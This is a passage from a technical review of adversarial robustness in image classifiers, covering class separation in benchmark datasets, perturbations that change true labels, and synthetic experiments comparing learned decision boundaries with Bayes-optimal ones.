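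These proofs also let the classifier be any measurable region, and no network is that flexible. When the classifier must come from a restricted family, the most accurate one may not be robust, even if the data determine a single Bayes rule. Suggala and colleagues study a linear problem in which every coordinate is equally informative but the classifier can use only half of them. The most accurate such classifier has an error rate less than 10 percentage points above the Bayes error, but its label-aware risk exceeds 95% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of order $1/\sqrt{d}$.

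If the margin condition holds, ordinary and adversarial training both approach Bayes classifiers as network capacity grows, so larger networks should be more robust after ordinary training and more accurate after adversarial training. Suggala and colleagues observed both trends on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using small perturbation budgets so that the margin condition would hold at least approximately. The trends fit the theory but are weak evidence about where the learned boundaries lie, since extra capacity can improve robustness and accuracy without bringing the boundary to the Bayes one.

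The TRADES loss, which Bartoldson and colleagues used for their CIFAR-10 networks, comes from a division of adversarial risk into natural error and boundary error, similar to the perimeter identity. As Bungert, Laux and Stinson note, TRADES essentially replaces the factor $\epsilon$ in front of the perimeter with an adjustable weight. A practitioner can therefore penalize data near the boundary more or less heavily without changing the maximum size of the perturbations.

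The largest gap between the theory and a trained network comes from finite data. The identity holds exactly for a training set as well as for the true distribution, but for a training set the perimeter counts only training images. If training images of different classes lie more than $2\epsilon$ apart, a sufficiently flexible network can fit every label with a boundary that stays at least $\epsilon$ from every training image, and any such boundary has a perimeter of zero. The architecture, loss and optimiser determine which of these boundaries training finds.

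## How far apart the classes in image datasets lie

In the standard image datasets, training images of different classes do lie more than $2\epsilon$ apart at the usual budgets. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from every training image to the nearest training image with a different label, and did the same for every test image. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house-number digits) and Restricted ImageNet, which covers a subset of the ImageNet classes. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the smallest distances were:

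| Dataset | Budget $\epsilon$ | Training to training | Test to training | Half the training distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The last column gives the limit below which the boxes around training images of different classes cannot overlap. For CIFAR-10 this limit is about 27/255, more than three times the usual budget of 8/255. SVHN has the smallest margin, with a limit only 1.5 times its budget. The distances are for datasets with a few bad examples removed, such as an SVHN image that appears twice with different labels.

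### An accurate and robust boundary exists

Yang and colleagues prove, by constructing a classifier, that the two-class argument about a gap of $2\epsilon$ also works for many classes. Suppose the true classes, not just their samples, lie at least $2r$ apart. The classifier gives every input one score per class, equal to the input's distance from the nearest member of that class divided by $r$, and predicts the class with the lowest score. A member of class $y$ has a score of 0 for $y$ and at least 2 for every other class. Moving it by less than $r$ changes each score by less than 1, so the score for $y$ stays below 1 and the others stay above 1. The classifier therefore makes no errors, and no perturbation shorter than $r$ can change its answer.

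Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in these datasets. The theory in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) assumes a perturbation budget much smaller than the distance between classes, citing their measurement. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) supports their conclusion by bounding the lowest robust error that any classifier could reach on the full training sets. The upper bound rises sharply only at $\ell_2$ budgets of about 3.0 for MNIST and 4.5 for CIFAR-10. At a budget of 2.0, the best certified networks already had errors of 44% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, so the distances between training images cannot explain these errors.

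The theorem depends on the distance between whole classes, but the measurements cover only samples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that closer pairs must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets. The theorem also does not show how to find the boundary. A new photograph of a cat could be 0.3 from the nearest dog in the training set and 0.5 from the nearest cat. A classifier based on distance to the training images would call it a dog, even though the classes were well separated.

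Yang and colleagues' own networks had this problem. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave a robust accuracy of about 93% on the training images but 44% on the test images, against a ten-step PGD attack. The learned boundary stayed clear of nearly all the training images but did not generalize to new ones. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap. It raised the robust test accuracy of the most heavily weighted version of TRADES from 48.6% to 52.3%, but did not improve plain adversarial training. Yang and colleagues therefore attribute the trade-off between robustness and accuracy to current training methods.

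Separation between labelled images is also weak evidence about the true classes, because a network can often fit wrong labels robustly too. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images (about 9,000) and trained a network adversarially at $\epsilon = 0.3$. The network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. Adversarial training therefore kept the network from learning some of the wrong labels, but it still learned most of them, at least on the unaltered images. Images in a space with hundreds of dimensions probably lie so far apart that a flexible network can give many of them their own small regions, whatever their labels.

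### Mixtures of images from another class

The distance between two images gives no information about the inputs between them. Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, tried to capture some of that by measuring the distance from each image to mixtures of images from another class. For a training image $x$ in $d$ dimensions, they take its $d$ nearest neighbours $x_1, \dots, x_d$ in one other class. (For CIFAR-10, $d$ is 3,072.) The convex hull of these neighbours is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. Projecting $x$ onto the hull means finding the average closest to it, at a distance of

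$$r'(x) = \min_{w} \Big\| x - \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_i \Big\|_2 \quad \text{with } w_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

To compute it, Kienitz and colleagues fit a linear support vector machine that separates $x$ from its neighbours with the widest possible gap, then reflect $x$ across the resulting boundary. They repeat this for every other class and every training image, and call the smallest distance $R^*$.

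The hull contains the neighbours themselves, so $r'(x)$ can never exceed the distance to the nearest of them. When it is less than half that distance, a robust classifier may need a curved boundary. Suppose one image of class A lies at (0, 0) in a plane, and two images of class B lie at (1, 2) and (1, −2). The nearest B image is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ away, so the discs around the three images do not overlap for any budget up to about 1.12. But the midpoint of the two B images, (1, 0), is only 1 away from the A image, so at a budget of 1.05 a robust classifier must label it as A. The boundary must then bend around the midpoint, because any half-plane that contains both B images also contains their midpoint.

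Whether the bend is correct depends on the true class of (1, 0):

- If it belongs to A, the true boundary bends too, and a straight boundary would be wrong.
- If it belongs to B, for example because class B fills the whole line $x_1 = 1$, then training at 1.05 teaches the network a wrong label.
- If it belongs to neither class, training still attaches a definite label to an input that has none.

In the last two cases, Kienitz and colleagues regard training at or above $R^*$ as adding label noise, and they treat $R^*$ as an upper limit on the budget. They compare it with half the smallest distance between two images of different classes, which is the limit that Yang and colleagues use. $R^*$ is not halved because the mixture is not a training image and has no disc of its own. In the $\ell_2$ norm, the figures are:

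| Dataset | Half the smallest distance between classes | $R^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.375 | 0.578 |
| SVHN | 0.788 | 0.255 |
| MNIST | 1.199 | 1.654 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.799 | 0.906 |

(Another table in the same paper gives different values for SVHN, 1.003 and 0.525, but their order is the same.) The mixtures cut the limit by more than half for CIFAR-10 and SVHN but do not lower it for MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

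Kienitz and colleagues found that most of the CIFAR-10 mixtures that lie closer than 1.375 are strongly blurred versions of the original image, with no clearly recognisable object, as one would expect from an average of many photographs. Only 132 of the 450,000 pairings of a training image with another class give a mixture this close. The training images in these pairings all show aeroplanes, birds, deer, frogs or ships. For the birds and ships, over 40% of the mixtures consist of aeroplanes, perhaps because all three often appear against plain blue or grey. Blurring changes a photograph less when it has little detail, so a blurred average can come close to it.

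The usual $\ell_2$ budget for CIFAR-10, 0.5, is just below $R^*$. The usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 is harder to judge. Changing 340 of the 3,072 colour values by 8/255 makes a perturbation longer than 0.578, which Kienitz and colleagues treat as a warning. But a perturbation that long need not lead to the mixture, which is within the budget only if no colour value differs by more than 8/255. A blur tends to concentrate its changes at edges, where the differences may exceed that limit.

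$R^*$ is too strict as a maximum budget for the whole dataset, because it comes from the single most extreme pairing. A blur close to one photograph of a bird is a reason to use a smaller budget around that photograph, but not around every photograph of a truck. $R^*$ also doesn't guarantee that smaller budgets are safe, since the true class could change at an input that is not a mixture of the neighbours.

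Adversarial training can also fail to fit the training set at budgets well below either limit. Sanyal and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0. Half the smallest distance is 1.375, so some boundary fits every label at that budget, yet the network classified only 86% of the unaltered training images correctly, compared with 99.98% after standard training. The images that adversarially trained networks got wrong included mislabelled ones and unusual members of their class. On two-dimensional data arranged in discs of various sizes, adversarial training ignored the smaller discs, much as the optimal classifier in the earlier example erased a narrow interval.

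### Whether robust boundaries are more complex

Several researchers had suggested that robust training needs a more complex decision boundary than standard training. Kienitz and colleagues, who measure complexity by the number of linear pieces, report that their experiments confirm this. They took thirteen robust networks from RobustBench, retrained each architecture with standard training, and classified the 132 close mixtures with both versions. The robust networks gave 61% to 95% of the mixtures the original image's label, compared with 43% to 64% for the retrained networks, and the robust network had the higher share in all thirteen pairs. A network that keeps the original label at a mixture and also labels the neighbours correctly must have a boundary that bends between them, as with (1, 0) in the plane.

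This is decent evidence that robust boundaries bend around more of these points, but much weaker evidence about the boundary as a whole. The retrained networks also kept the original label for about half the mixtures, so their boundaries bend there too, and nobody counted the pieces of either boundary. All 132 mixtures lie within 1.375 of a training image, and robust training is meant to keep labels constant over short distances, so the result may be another sign of larger boundary distances. Retraining also removed any extra data or augmentation the robust networks had used, so the training objective was not the only difference.

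The blurs also limit the conclusion. If most of the mixtures show no recognisable object, no label is correct for them, and bending a boundary to include them brings it no closer to the true classes. The networks' confidence on the blurs may be more relevant. Most of the robust networks were less confident on them than their retrained counterparts, which is sensible for images without a clear class, but a few were at least as confident.

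Kienitz and colleagues also added a larger set of mixtures to the CIFAR-10 training data, the 26,608 that lie closer to an image than half that image's distance to its nearest neighbour in another class. Test accuracy fell when these mixtures were given the original image's label and rose when they were given the neighbours' label. On SVHN, accuracy fell with either label. The CIFAR-10 result fits the view that adversarial training with a budget large enough to reach the mixtures teaches networks wrong labels, but these networks had ordinary training on fixed mixtures.

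Sanyal and colleagues, by contrast, argue that standard training produces boundaries too simple to be robust. A simplified version of their example has class 0 at the points $(a, a)$ and class 1 at $(a, a+1)$, for every whole number $a$. The line $x_2 = x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}$ separates the classes perfectly, as does a staircase that runs halfway between neighbouring points of different classes. The line passes 0.35 from every point, while the staircase stays 0.5 away. If an attacker can move any point by up to 0.4, the staircase still classifies every point correctly, but no straight line can.

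Their theorem covers data spread over discs around such points. It guarantees that straight boundaries have an adversarial error of at least 0.05%, which is tiny, so the experiments matter more. Sanyal and colleagues trained three small networks on coloured blobs in a plane. Standard training gave far simpler boundaries than a nearest-neighbour classifier, but much narrower margins. On data like the staircase example, adversarial training gave the most complicated boundary and the largest margin.

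A boundary that looks more complicated is not necessarily harder to learn. The rule behind the staircase rounds each coordinate to the nearest whole number and checks whether the sum is odd or even. Its boundary looks complicated only when drawn in the original coordinates. The rule belongs to a family with a slightly lower VC dimension than straight lines, where the VC dimension is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way.

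The staircase also shows how a robust boundary can be flatter near the data and still need more pieces overall. The part of the staircase nearest to each point is the middle of a flat step, where the curvature is zero, and the corners are about 0.71 away. Adding small, sharp ripples to the straight line would make it bend strongly near the data, but its overall course would still be simple. Measurements near real images could therefore find that robust training flattens the boundary without contradicting Sanyal and colleagues, whose claim is about the boundary's route between groups of images. A count of linear pieces could be higher for either boundary, depending on whether it includes the ripples.

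### Perturbations that change the true class

A budget can pass the separation test and still be large enough to change an input's true class. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied what they call invariance adversarial examples, which are inputs perturbed within the budget so that their true class changes but the classifier's label does not. The usual objective rewards a network for this mistake, whereas the label-aware risk of Suggala and colleagues would not.

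To make such images for MNIST, they took a test digit and searched for a similar training digit of another class, allowing for small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. They then moved the test digit towards it as far as the $\ell_\infty$ budget permitted. They produced 100 images this way at each budget, and one author edited 50 more by hand. Forty people classified the altered images, mixed with unaltered digits. An attack counted as a success if at least 70% of the people gave the image the same new label.

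| Budget | Automated images with a new human label | Hand-edited images with a new human label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

None of the unaltered digits changed label. By the separation test, any MNIST budget up to 0.37 is safe, so 0.3 should have been harmless. The test fails partly because of how the $\ell_\infty$ norm treats high-contrast images. Two images made only of black and white pixels are at distance 1 if even one pixel differs, even if both show the same digit. MNIST images are nearly black and white, so the smallest distance between classes, 0.737, reflects contrast more than class. The dataset also contains only tidy, centred digits, so the measurement doesn't include the half-erased ones that people would read differently.

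On the images that people relabelled after changes within a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. The second result is nearly inevitable, because the training taught the network to keep its label under changes of that size. More surprisingly, training with smaller budgets also reduced agreement with people on these images, even though it does not require the label to stay fixed over such large changes. On this evidence, robust training moved the boundary away from the human one in at least some directions. However, there were few images, and the ordinary network also disagreed with the new label on most of them.

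The clearest case is a network whose designers proved that it keeps the correct label for 87% of MNIST test images under every perturbation up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated images with perturbations up to that size, Tramèr and colleagues found that the network's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but the human labels only 63%. On the hand-edited images, its answers matched the human labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it covers perturbed images that no longer belong to their original class.

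To explain how such a network can do well on ordinary test data, Tramèr and colleagues construct a dataset with two important features. The first takes the values ±0.5 and defines the true class, so a perturbation just above 0.5 can change the class. The second takes the values ±1 and almost always agrees with the class in the dataset, but not outside it. A classifier that uses only the second feature is highly accurate on the dataset and robust to perturbations of up to 0.99, even though it ignores the feature that defines the class. MNIST seems to contain features like the second one. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts fairly well whether a digit is an 8, and remains predictive under perturbations of up to 0.4. Adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training made networks agree with people more often, but at large perturbation budgets they still did worse than the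 ordinary network.

No single budget can avoid both kinds of error if distance does not follow the true classes. Let $\epsilon^*(x)$ be the length of the smallest perturbation that moves $x$ into another true class. Training with a budget above $\epsilon^*(x)$ pushes the network to assign a wrong label to some points near $x$. A smaller budget does not prevent errors on longer perturbations that keep the true class. On an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch, an $\ell_2$ perturbation of length 19 can replace the bird with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is barely visible. Changing the norm would help only if every image were closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another. Tramèr and colleagues show that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because with it, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify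 everything else.

In earlier work on CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled people. This is below the 27/255 that the separation between classes allows, so perturbation budgets near that limit are too large by human judgement.

### Human labels at the standard CIFAR-10 budget

A small human study by Bartoldson and colleagues found that the true class of some images changes even at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under attack. Three people and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions, and the people marked each answer as low or high confidence. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the whole test set.

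In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive, because the attack had added signs of another class. The other invalid images were ambiguous and showed no clear object. Removing all 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, so it still fails on about a fifth of the valid images.

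The human accuracy of about 90% counts the images that people classified correctly plus the 7,371 that the network did, assuming that people would get all of those right too. This figure is close to the ceiling that the same researchers predict for adversarial training with unlimited computation. The agreement is suggestive, but all three people tested belonged to the research team. They also made errors on the unaltered versions of these images, so some of the 727 were probably hard to recognise even before the attack. The study tested people only on images that the network got wrong, so it could not detect the mistake that Tramèr and colleagues found on MNIST, where people changed their answer and the network did not. Such cases would have counted as successes for the network.

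For evaluation, Bartoldson and colleagues propose keeping the budget and removing the invalid images. Their preliminary results suggest that attacks during training create invalid images too, but training is harder to fix this way. Lowering the budget for every image would prevent some of these, but it would also give up protection around images that are far from the true boundary. Some training methods already choose a separate budget for each image, but choosing it correctly requires knowing how far the image is from the true boundary, which is part of what the network is supposed to learn.

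## Experiments in which the true boundary is known

Distances between photographs limit where a robust boundary can run, but they don't show where the true one is. In synthetic datasets the generating rule is known, so we can compare a network's boundary directly with the true one. The main network experiments of this kind date from 2018 to 2020, so their results reflect the training methods of those years. Several come with proofs that hold for any classifier.

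### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, drew inputs from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. Each input's class is the sphere it comes from. Any surface between the spheres classifies perfectly, and the one with the widest margin is a sphere of radius 1.15. A network with two hidden layers, trained in the ordinary way on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new points.

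They then searched for errors with PGD, moving the input back onto its own sphere after every step so that its true class could not change. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The network's boundary was close to the ideal circle in random two-dimensional slices but badly warped in slices through the worst errors, where the network confidently classified some inputs as inner-sphere points even though they were more than 2 from the centre.

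These perturbations are a sign of a wrong boundary because the perturbed inputs are still on the inner sphere, not because the perturbations are short. The ideal boundary is only 0.15 from the inner sphere, so an attacker who could leave the sphere would defeat even the ideal classifier with a shorter step. The ideal classifier's robust accuracy, as usually measured, would therefore be zero at a budget of 0.18.

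Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network whose hidden units square their inputs. After a rotation of the coordinates, its boundary is the ellipsoid

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1,$$

and it makes no errors if and only if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. With unlimited training data, all 500 coefficients ended up in that range. With a million training points, most of them did not (the paper gives both 325 and 394 as the number outside it), yet the network again made no errors on 20 million random points.

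Averaging explains how so many wrong coefficients can give so few errors. The squared coordinates of a point on the inner sphere add up to 1, and in 500 dimensions a random point has no large ones, so their weighted sum is close to the average coefficient. If that average is 0.8, random inner points score about 0.8 and random outer points about 1.35, so both are classified correctly. But the point where the inner sphere meets an axis with $\alpha_i = 1.5$ scores 1.5 and gets the wrong label. Random test data almost never include such a point, but an attack moves towards it.

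When training started from a perfect boundary, it lowered the average loss on test data but pushed coefficients out of the correct range, and after 1,000 steps the attack found errors.

For this dataset, Gilmer and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every classifier. If a classifier labels a share $p$ of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a random point on it to the nearest error is at most about

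$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions. For $n = 500$, this is 0.10 at an accuracy of 99% and still only 0.21 at 99.9999%. The errors are as far as possible from the other points when they form a cap around one pole. In high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's area lies close to its equator, so even a small cap comes close to most points. Sixty networks of three different architectures came near this limit, which means their errors were about as far away as their error rates allowed.

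A robust classifier is still possible, because the limit does not apply to a classifier with no errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes robust training of standard networks on the spheres as extremely difficult in high dimensions, but constructs a near-perfect robust classifier from a modest number of training points. The construction uses the fact that two random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius $r$ are almost always about $r\sqrt{2}$ apart, which is 1.41 for the inner sphere and 1.84 for the outer one.

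The limit is much looser for photographs, which are not spread evenly over spheres. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, and the average distance to its errors was 1.3, so its boundary could be much farther from the images even if it made just as many errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry and says it probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

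### Thin data in many dimensions

The errors in the sphere experiments lie on the data manifold, while Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, studied errors near the manifold but not on it. They assume that each class occupies a low-dimensional manifold and that every input within $\epsilon$ of that manifold belongs to that class. Their ideal boundary is the set of points equally close to two class manifolds and no closer to any other.

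One of their datasets consists of 1,000 random points from each of two circles in a plane, with radii 1 and 3. They then added dimensions in which every input is zero. The ideal boundary stays a distance of 1 from both circles, however many dimensions there are. Networks with standard training became steadily easier to attack as the number of dimensions grew. With about 500 dimensions, 93% of the perturbations from a one-step attack were within 10 degrees of a direction at right angles to the circle. This matches the prediction of the tilted-boundary account, in a network that can learn curved boundaries.

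Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested adversarial training on two parallel squares, each 20 by 20 and 2 apart, again with extra dimensions in which the data do not vary. The true boundary is the flat surface halfway between the squares. The 450 training points form a grid on each square, and the test points lie at the centres of the grid cells. The training used PGD attacks with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, the distance from each square to the true boundary. Attacks with smaller budgets still succeeded, and the budget they needed shrank as the number of dimensions grew. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, made no errors at any budget below 1.

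More training data helped the networks, especially when there were few extra dimensions. But even with 6,498 training points, adversarial training produced a less robust classifier than nearest neighbours did with 450.

The grid shows why. A test point at the centre of a cell is already about 1 away from the nearest training points, so almost any move off the square takes it outside every ball that adversarial training covers. More generally, consider an input at height $h$ above one square whose nearest training point on that square is a distance $s$ to the side. A training ball of radius 1 contains the input only if

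$$s \le \sqrt{1 - h^2}.$$

Nearest neighbours is certain to label it correctly under a weaker condition. The distance to the correct training point is $\sqrt{s^2 + h^2}$, while every training point on the other square is at least $2 - h$ away, so it is enough that

$$s < 2\sqrt{1 - h}.$$

At $h = 0.5$, the nearest training point can be up to 0.87 to the side under the first condition and up to 1.41 under the second. Covering a flat manifold of dimension $k$ with balls therefore takes about $1.63^k$ times as many training points under the first condition as under the second, which is 2.7 times as many for the squares and about 135 times as many for $k = 10$.

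The balls also fill very little of the space around the data. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's bound for the squares is roughly $\pi/d$ of the volume within the budget, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, or 0.6% when $d$ is 500. Adversarial training does not constrain the boundary in the rest of that volume, which could contribute to the gap that Yang and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 between robust accuracy on training and test images.

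The comparison favours nearest neighbours, because if both squares have the same grid, as the description suggests, the nearest-neighbour boundary coincides exactly with the true one. For photographs, pixel distance is a much less reliable indicator of class. The proofs also treat adversarial training as guaranteeing correct labels only inside the balls, although real networks extrapolate to some extent. A follow-up, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019), proposes a modified form of adversarial training based on Voronoi cells, each of which contains the inputs closer to one training point than to any other.

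The norm used in training also affects where the boundary should go. For two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions with radii 1 and 3, the boundary most robust in the $\ell_2$ norm is a sphere of radius 2, which is 1 away from both. By Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula, the boundary most robust in the $\ell_\infty$ norm comes within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.12 of the inner sphere. Both boundaries classify the data perfectly, but a perfect $\ell_\infty$ defence can still leave the boundary very close to the data in the $\ell_2$ norm.

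Robust training can bring a boundary closer to the true shape if the network is large enough. In the plane, the boundary of a network with standard ReLU units is made of straight segments. To stay at least $\epsilon$ away from circles of radius 1 and 3, it needs at least

$$\frac{\pi}{\arccos\big((1+\epsilon)/(3-\epsilon)\big)}$$

segments. A triangle is enough to separate the circles without a margin, but a budget of 0.9 requires at least eight segments. The larger budget forces the polygon to follow the ideal circle of radius 2 more closely.

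On MNIST, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared a nearest-neighbour classifier with a network adversarially trained on perturbations of up to 0.3. An attack designed for nearest neighbours changed that classifier's predictions but not the network's. But the altered digits had started to look like digits of another class. The network classified one of them as a 0 with a confidence of 0.91, though Khoury and Hadfield-Menell judged that most people would read it as an 8. They take this as evidence that nearest neighbours had learned more of the human boundary. They show only four digits, but Tramèr and colleagues later found the same kind of error in a larger human study.

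### Images with a computable Bayes classifier

Experiments with circles and squares teach us little about how convolutional networks handle images, so Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, built image datasets for which they could calculate the Bayes classifier. They fitted a separate probability model to real images from each of two classes, such as smiling and unsmiling faces, then drew new images from the two models. Each model is a mixture of many normal distributions, each spread out along a few directions and narrow in all the others. The models give the probability density of any image, and the Bayes classifier picks the class with the higher density.

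This method produced 12 face datasets and 3 digit datasets. The images are somewhat blurred but realistic. When tested on real photographs in five face tasks, networks trained on the artificial images were on average only 5 percentage points less accurate than networks trained on real photographs.

Each dataset has two versions. In the symmetric version, all the normal distributions have the same small variance in their narrow directions. Richardson and Weiss prove that, as this variance shrinks, the distance from almost every image to the Bayes boundary stays at least half the distance between the two classes' manifolds, regardless of the number of dimensions. In the asymmetric version, each class also has a component with a much larger variance, and the Bayes boundary is very close to the data.

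A one-dimensional example shows why unequal variances have this effect. Suppose both classes have mean zero, but the standard deviation is 0.001 for class 1 and 1 for class 2. The Bayes boundary is then at about ±0.0037. A value of 0.005 is almost impossible for class 1 but ordinary for class 2, so moving an input from 0 to 0.005 changes its most probable class. The Bayes classifier is right more than 99% of the time, but nearly every class 1 input is within 0.004 of the boundary.

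The image datasets behave the same way. To change the Bayes classifier's label for a male or female face took an average $\ell_2$ perturbation of 0.9 in the asymmetric version and 3.3 in the symmetric one. Perturbations below 1.5 are almost invisible on these faces, while those around 3 are obvious. Richardson and Weiss then trained several classifiers on the symmetric datasets and measured the average perturbation needed to change their labels:

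| Dataset | Bayes classifier | Convolutional network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The convolutional networks classified 98% to 100% of the unaltered test images correctly in all 15 datasets, but their boundaries were much closer to the images than the Bayes boundary was. Making the networks wider or deeper did not help, and neither did using up to a million training images. An RBF SVM is a support vector machine whose score depends on the distances from an input to some of the training images, so its boundary can curve. It learned a more distant boundary from the same training data, so the data contained enough information for one.

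Richardson and Weiss also trained networks with TRADES, using several weights on the robustness term. Only one weight gave a robust network, and that network was considerably less accurate than both the Bayes classifier and the RBF SVM. Robustness does not require this loss of accuracy here, because the Bayes classifier is both robust and almost perfectly accurate. In this experiment, adversarial training moved the boundary away from the data without bringing it to the Bayes boundary. The experiment tested one adversarial training method on small networks, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved a great deal since.

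The RBF SVM results also have limitations. The SVM's accuracy on the symmetric face datasets ranged from 86% to 100%, and the averages leave out images on which the attack failed. In tests on pairs of real CIFAR-10 classes, the SVM was harder to fool than the convolutional network but 7% less accurate on average. Similar boundary distances do not show that two boundaries are in the same place, and Richardson and Weiss did not measure how often the classifiers agree on inputs away from the data.

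### Which features the boundary depends on

An average distance doesn't show in which directions the boundary is close. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured the $\ell_2$ distance to the boundary while allowing the input to change only along a chosen set of directions. The larger this distance, the less the network's label depends on changes along those directions.

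Their first dataset has 100 dimensions. The classes differ by a feature of size 5 along a single direction, and the other 99 directions contain random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A network with ten hidden layers classified every test input correctly. The median distance to its boundary was 2.50 along the informative direction, 12.36 when the search could use all 99 uninformative directions, and 102 when it could use only a random set of three of them.

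The true boundary is parallel to all the uninformative directions, so moving along them should not change the label. The two medians, 2.50 and 12.36, correspond to a straight boundary tilted by about 11 degrees. Standard training therefore came fairly close to the true boundary on this dataset, unlike in the experiments with circles. The noise in the uninformative directions probably explains this difference, since the circle data have no variation in those directions that could reveal a tilt.

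In another dataset, either of two features is enough to classify every input. Along the linear feature, the two classes lie on opposite sides of zero, each at a small distance $\epsilon$ from it, so one flat boundary separates them. Along the alternating feature, the class changes every 10 units, so a network needs many boundaries but can keep each of them 5 units from the data. When $\epsilon$ was below 0.2, the network used the alternating feature almost exclusively. Above 0.5, it switched abruptly to the linear feature. Its boundary was then about half a unit from the data, although one about ten times further away would have been just as accurate.

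This preference for simple features is known as simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) measures the simplicity of a feature by how many linear pieces a classifier needs to get the best accuracy from it alone. One of its datasets combines a linear feature with several features in which the classes alternate over five bands, and another combines one five-band feature with several seven-band features. The paper tested whether trained networks could still rank the inputs correctly after some of the features were randomised, so that they no longer carried information about the class. Randomising the simplest feature reduced the ranking score from a perfect 1.0 to 0.5, which is chance, while randomising all the others left it unchanged. The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and adding more complex features did not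 change it.

Simplicity bias seems to have limits, since the network in the experiment with two competing features chose the more complicated feature when the linear one was small enough. "Simple" is also hard to define outside such datasets. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier work lacked a general definition of a feature and had to rely on partly synthetic data. The paper gives a rigorous definition and establishes the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

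Whether adversarial training corrects the bias should depend on which feature is fragile. An attacker with a budget larger than $\epsilon$ could reverse the linear feature, so the network would have to use the alternating one. But if the simple feature were robust and the true class depended on a fragile, complicated one, adversarial training would make the network rely more on the wrong feature. The two-feature example from Tramèr and colleagues has this problem.

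### Coarse and fine detail in real images

In real images nobody knows the informative features in advance, but researchers can remove or rearrange them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies for broad shapes and high frequencies for fine detail. For networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close to the images along low frequencies and far from them along high ones. When the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks, the distances largely swapped too, so the pattern came mostly from the data rather than the architecture.

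For CIFAR-10 networks, the distance to the boundary was similar across all frequencies, which suggests that they also use fine detail. To check this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the high frequencies from the training images. A network trained on the filtered images had a boundary that stayed far away along high frequencies, and it lost only about 3 percentage points of accuracy on the original test images. A network trained on the original images classified only 27.45% of the filtered ones correctly, so it had come to depend on fine detail even though a network can do almost as well without it.

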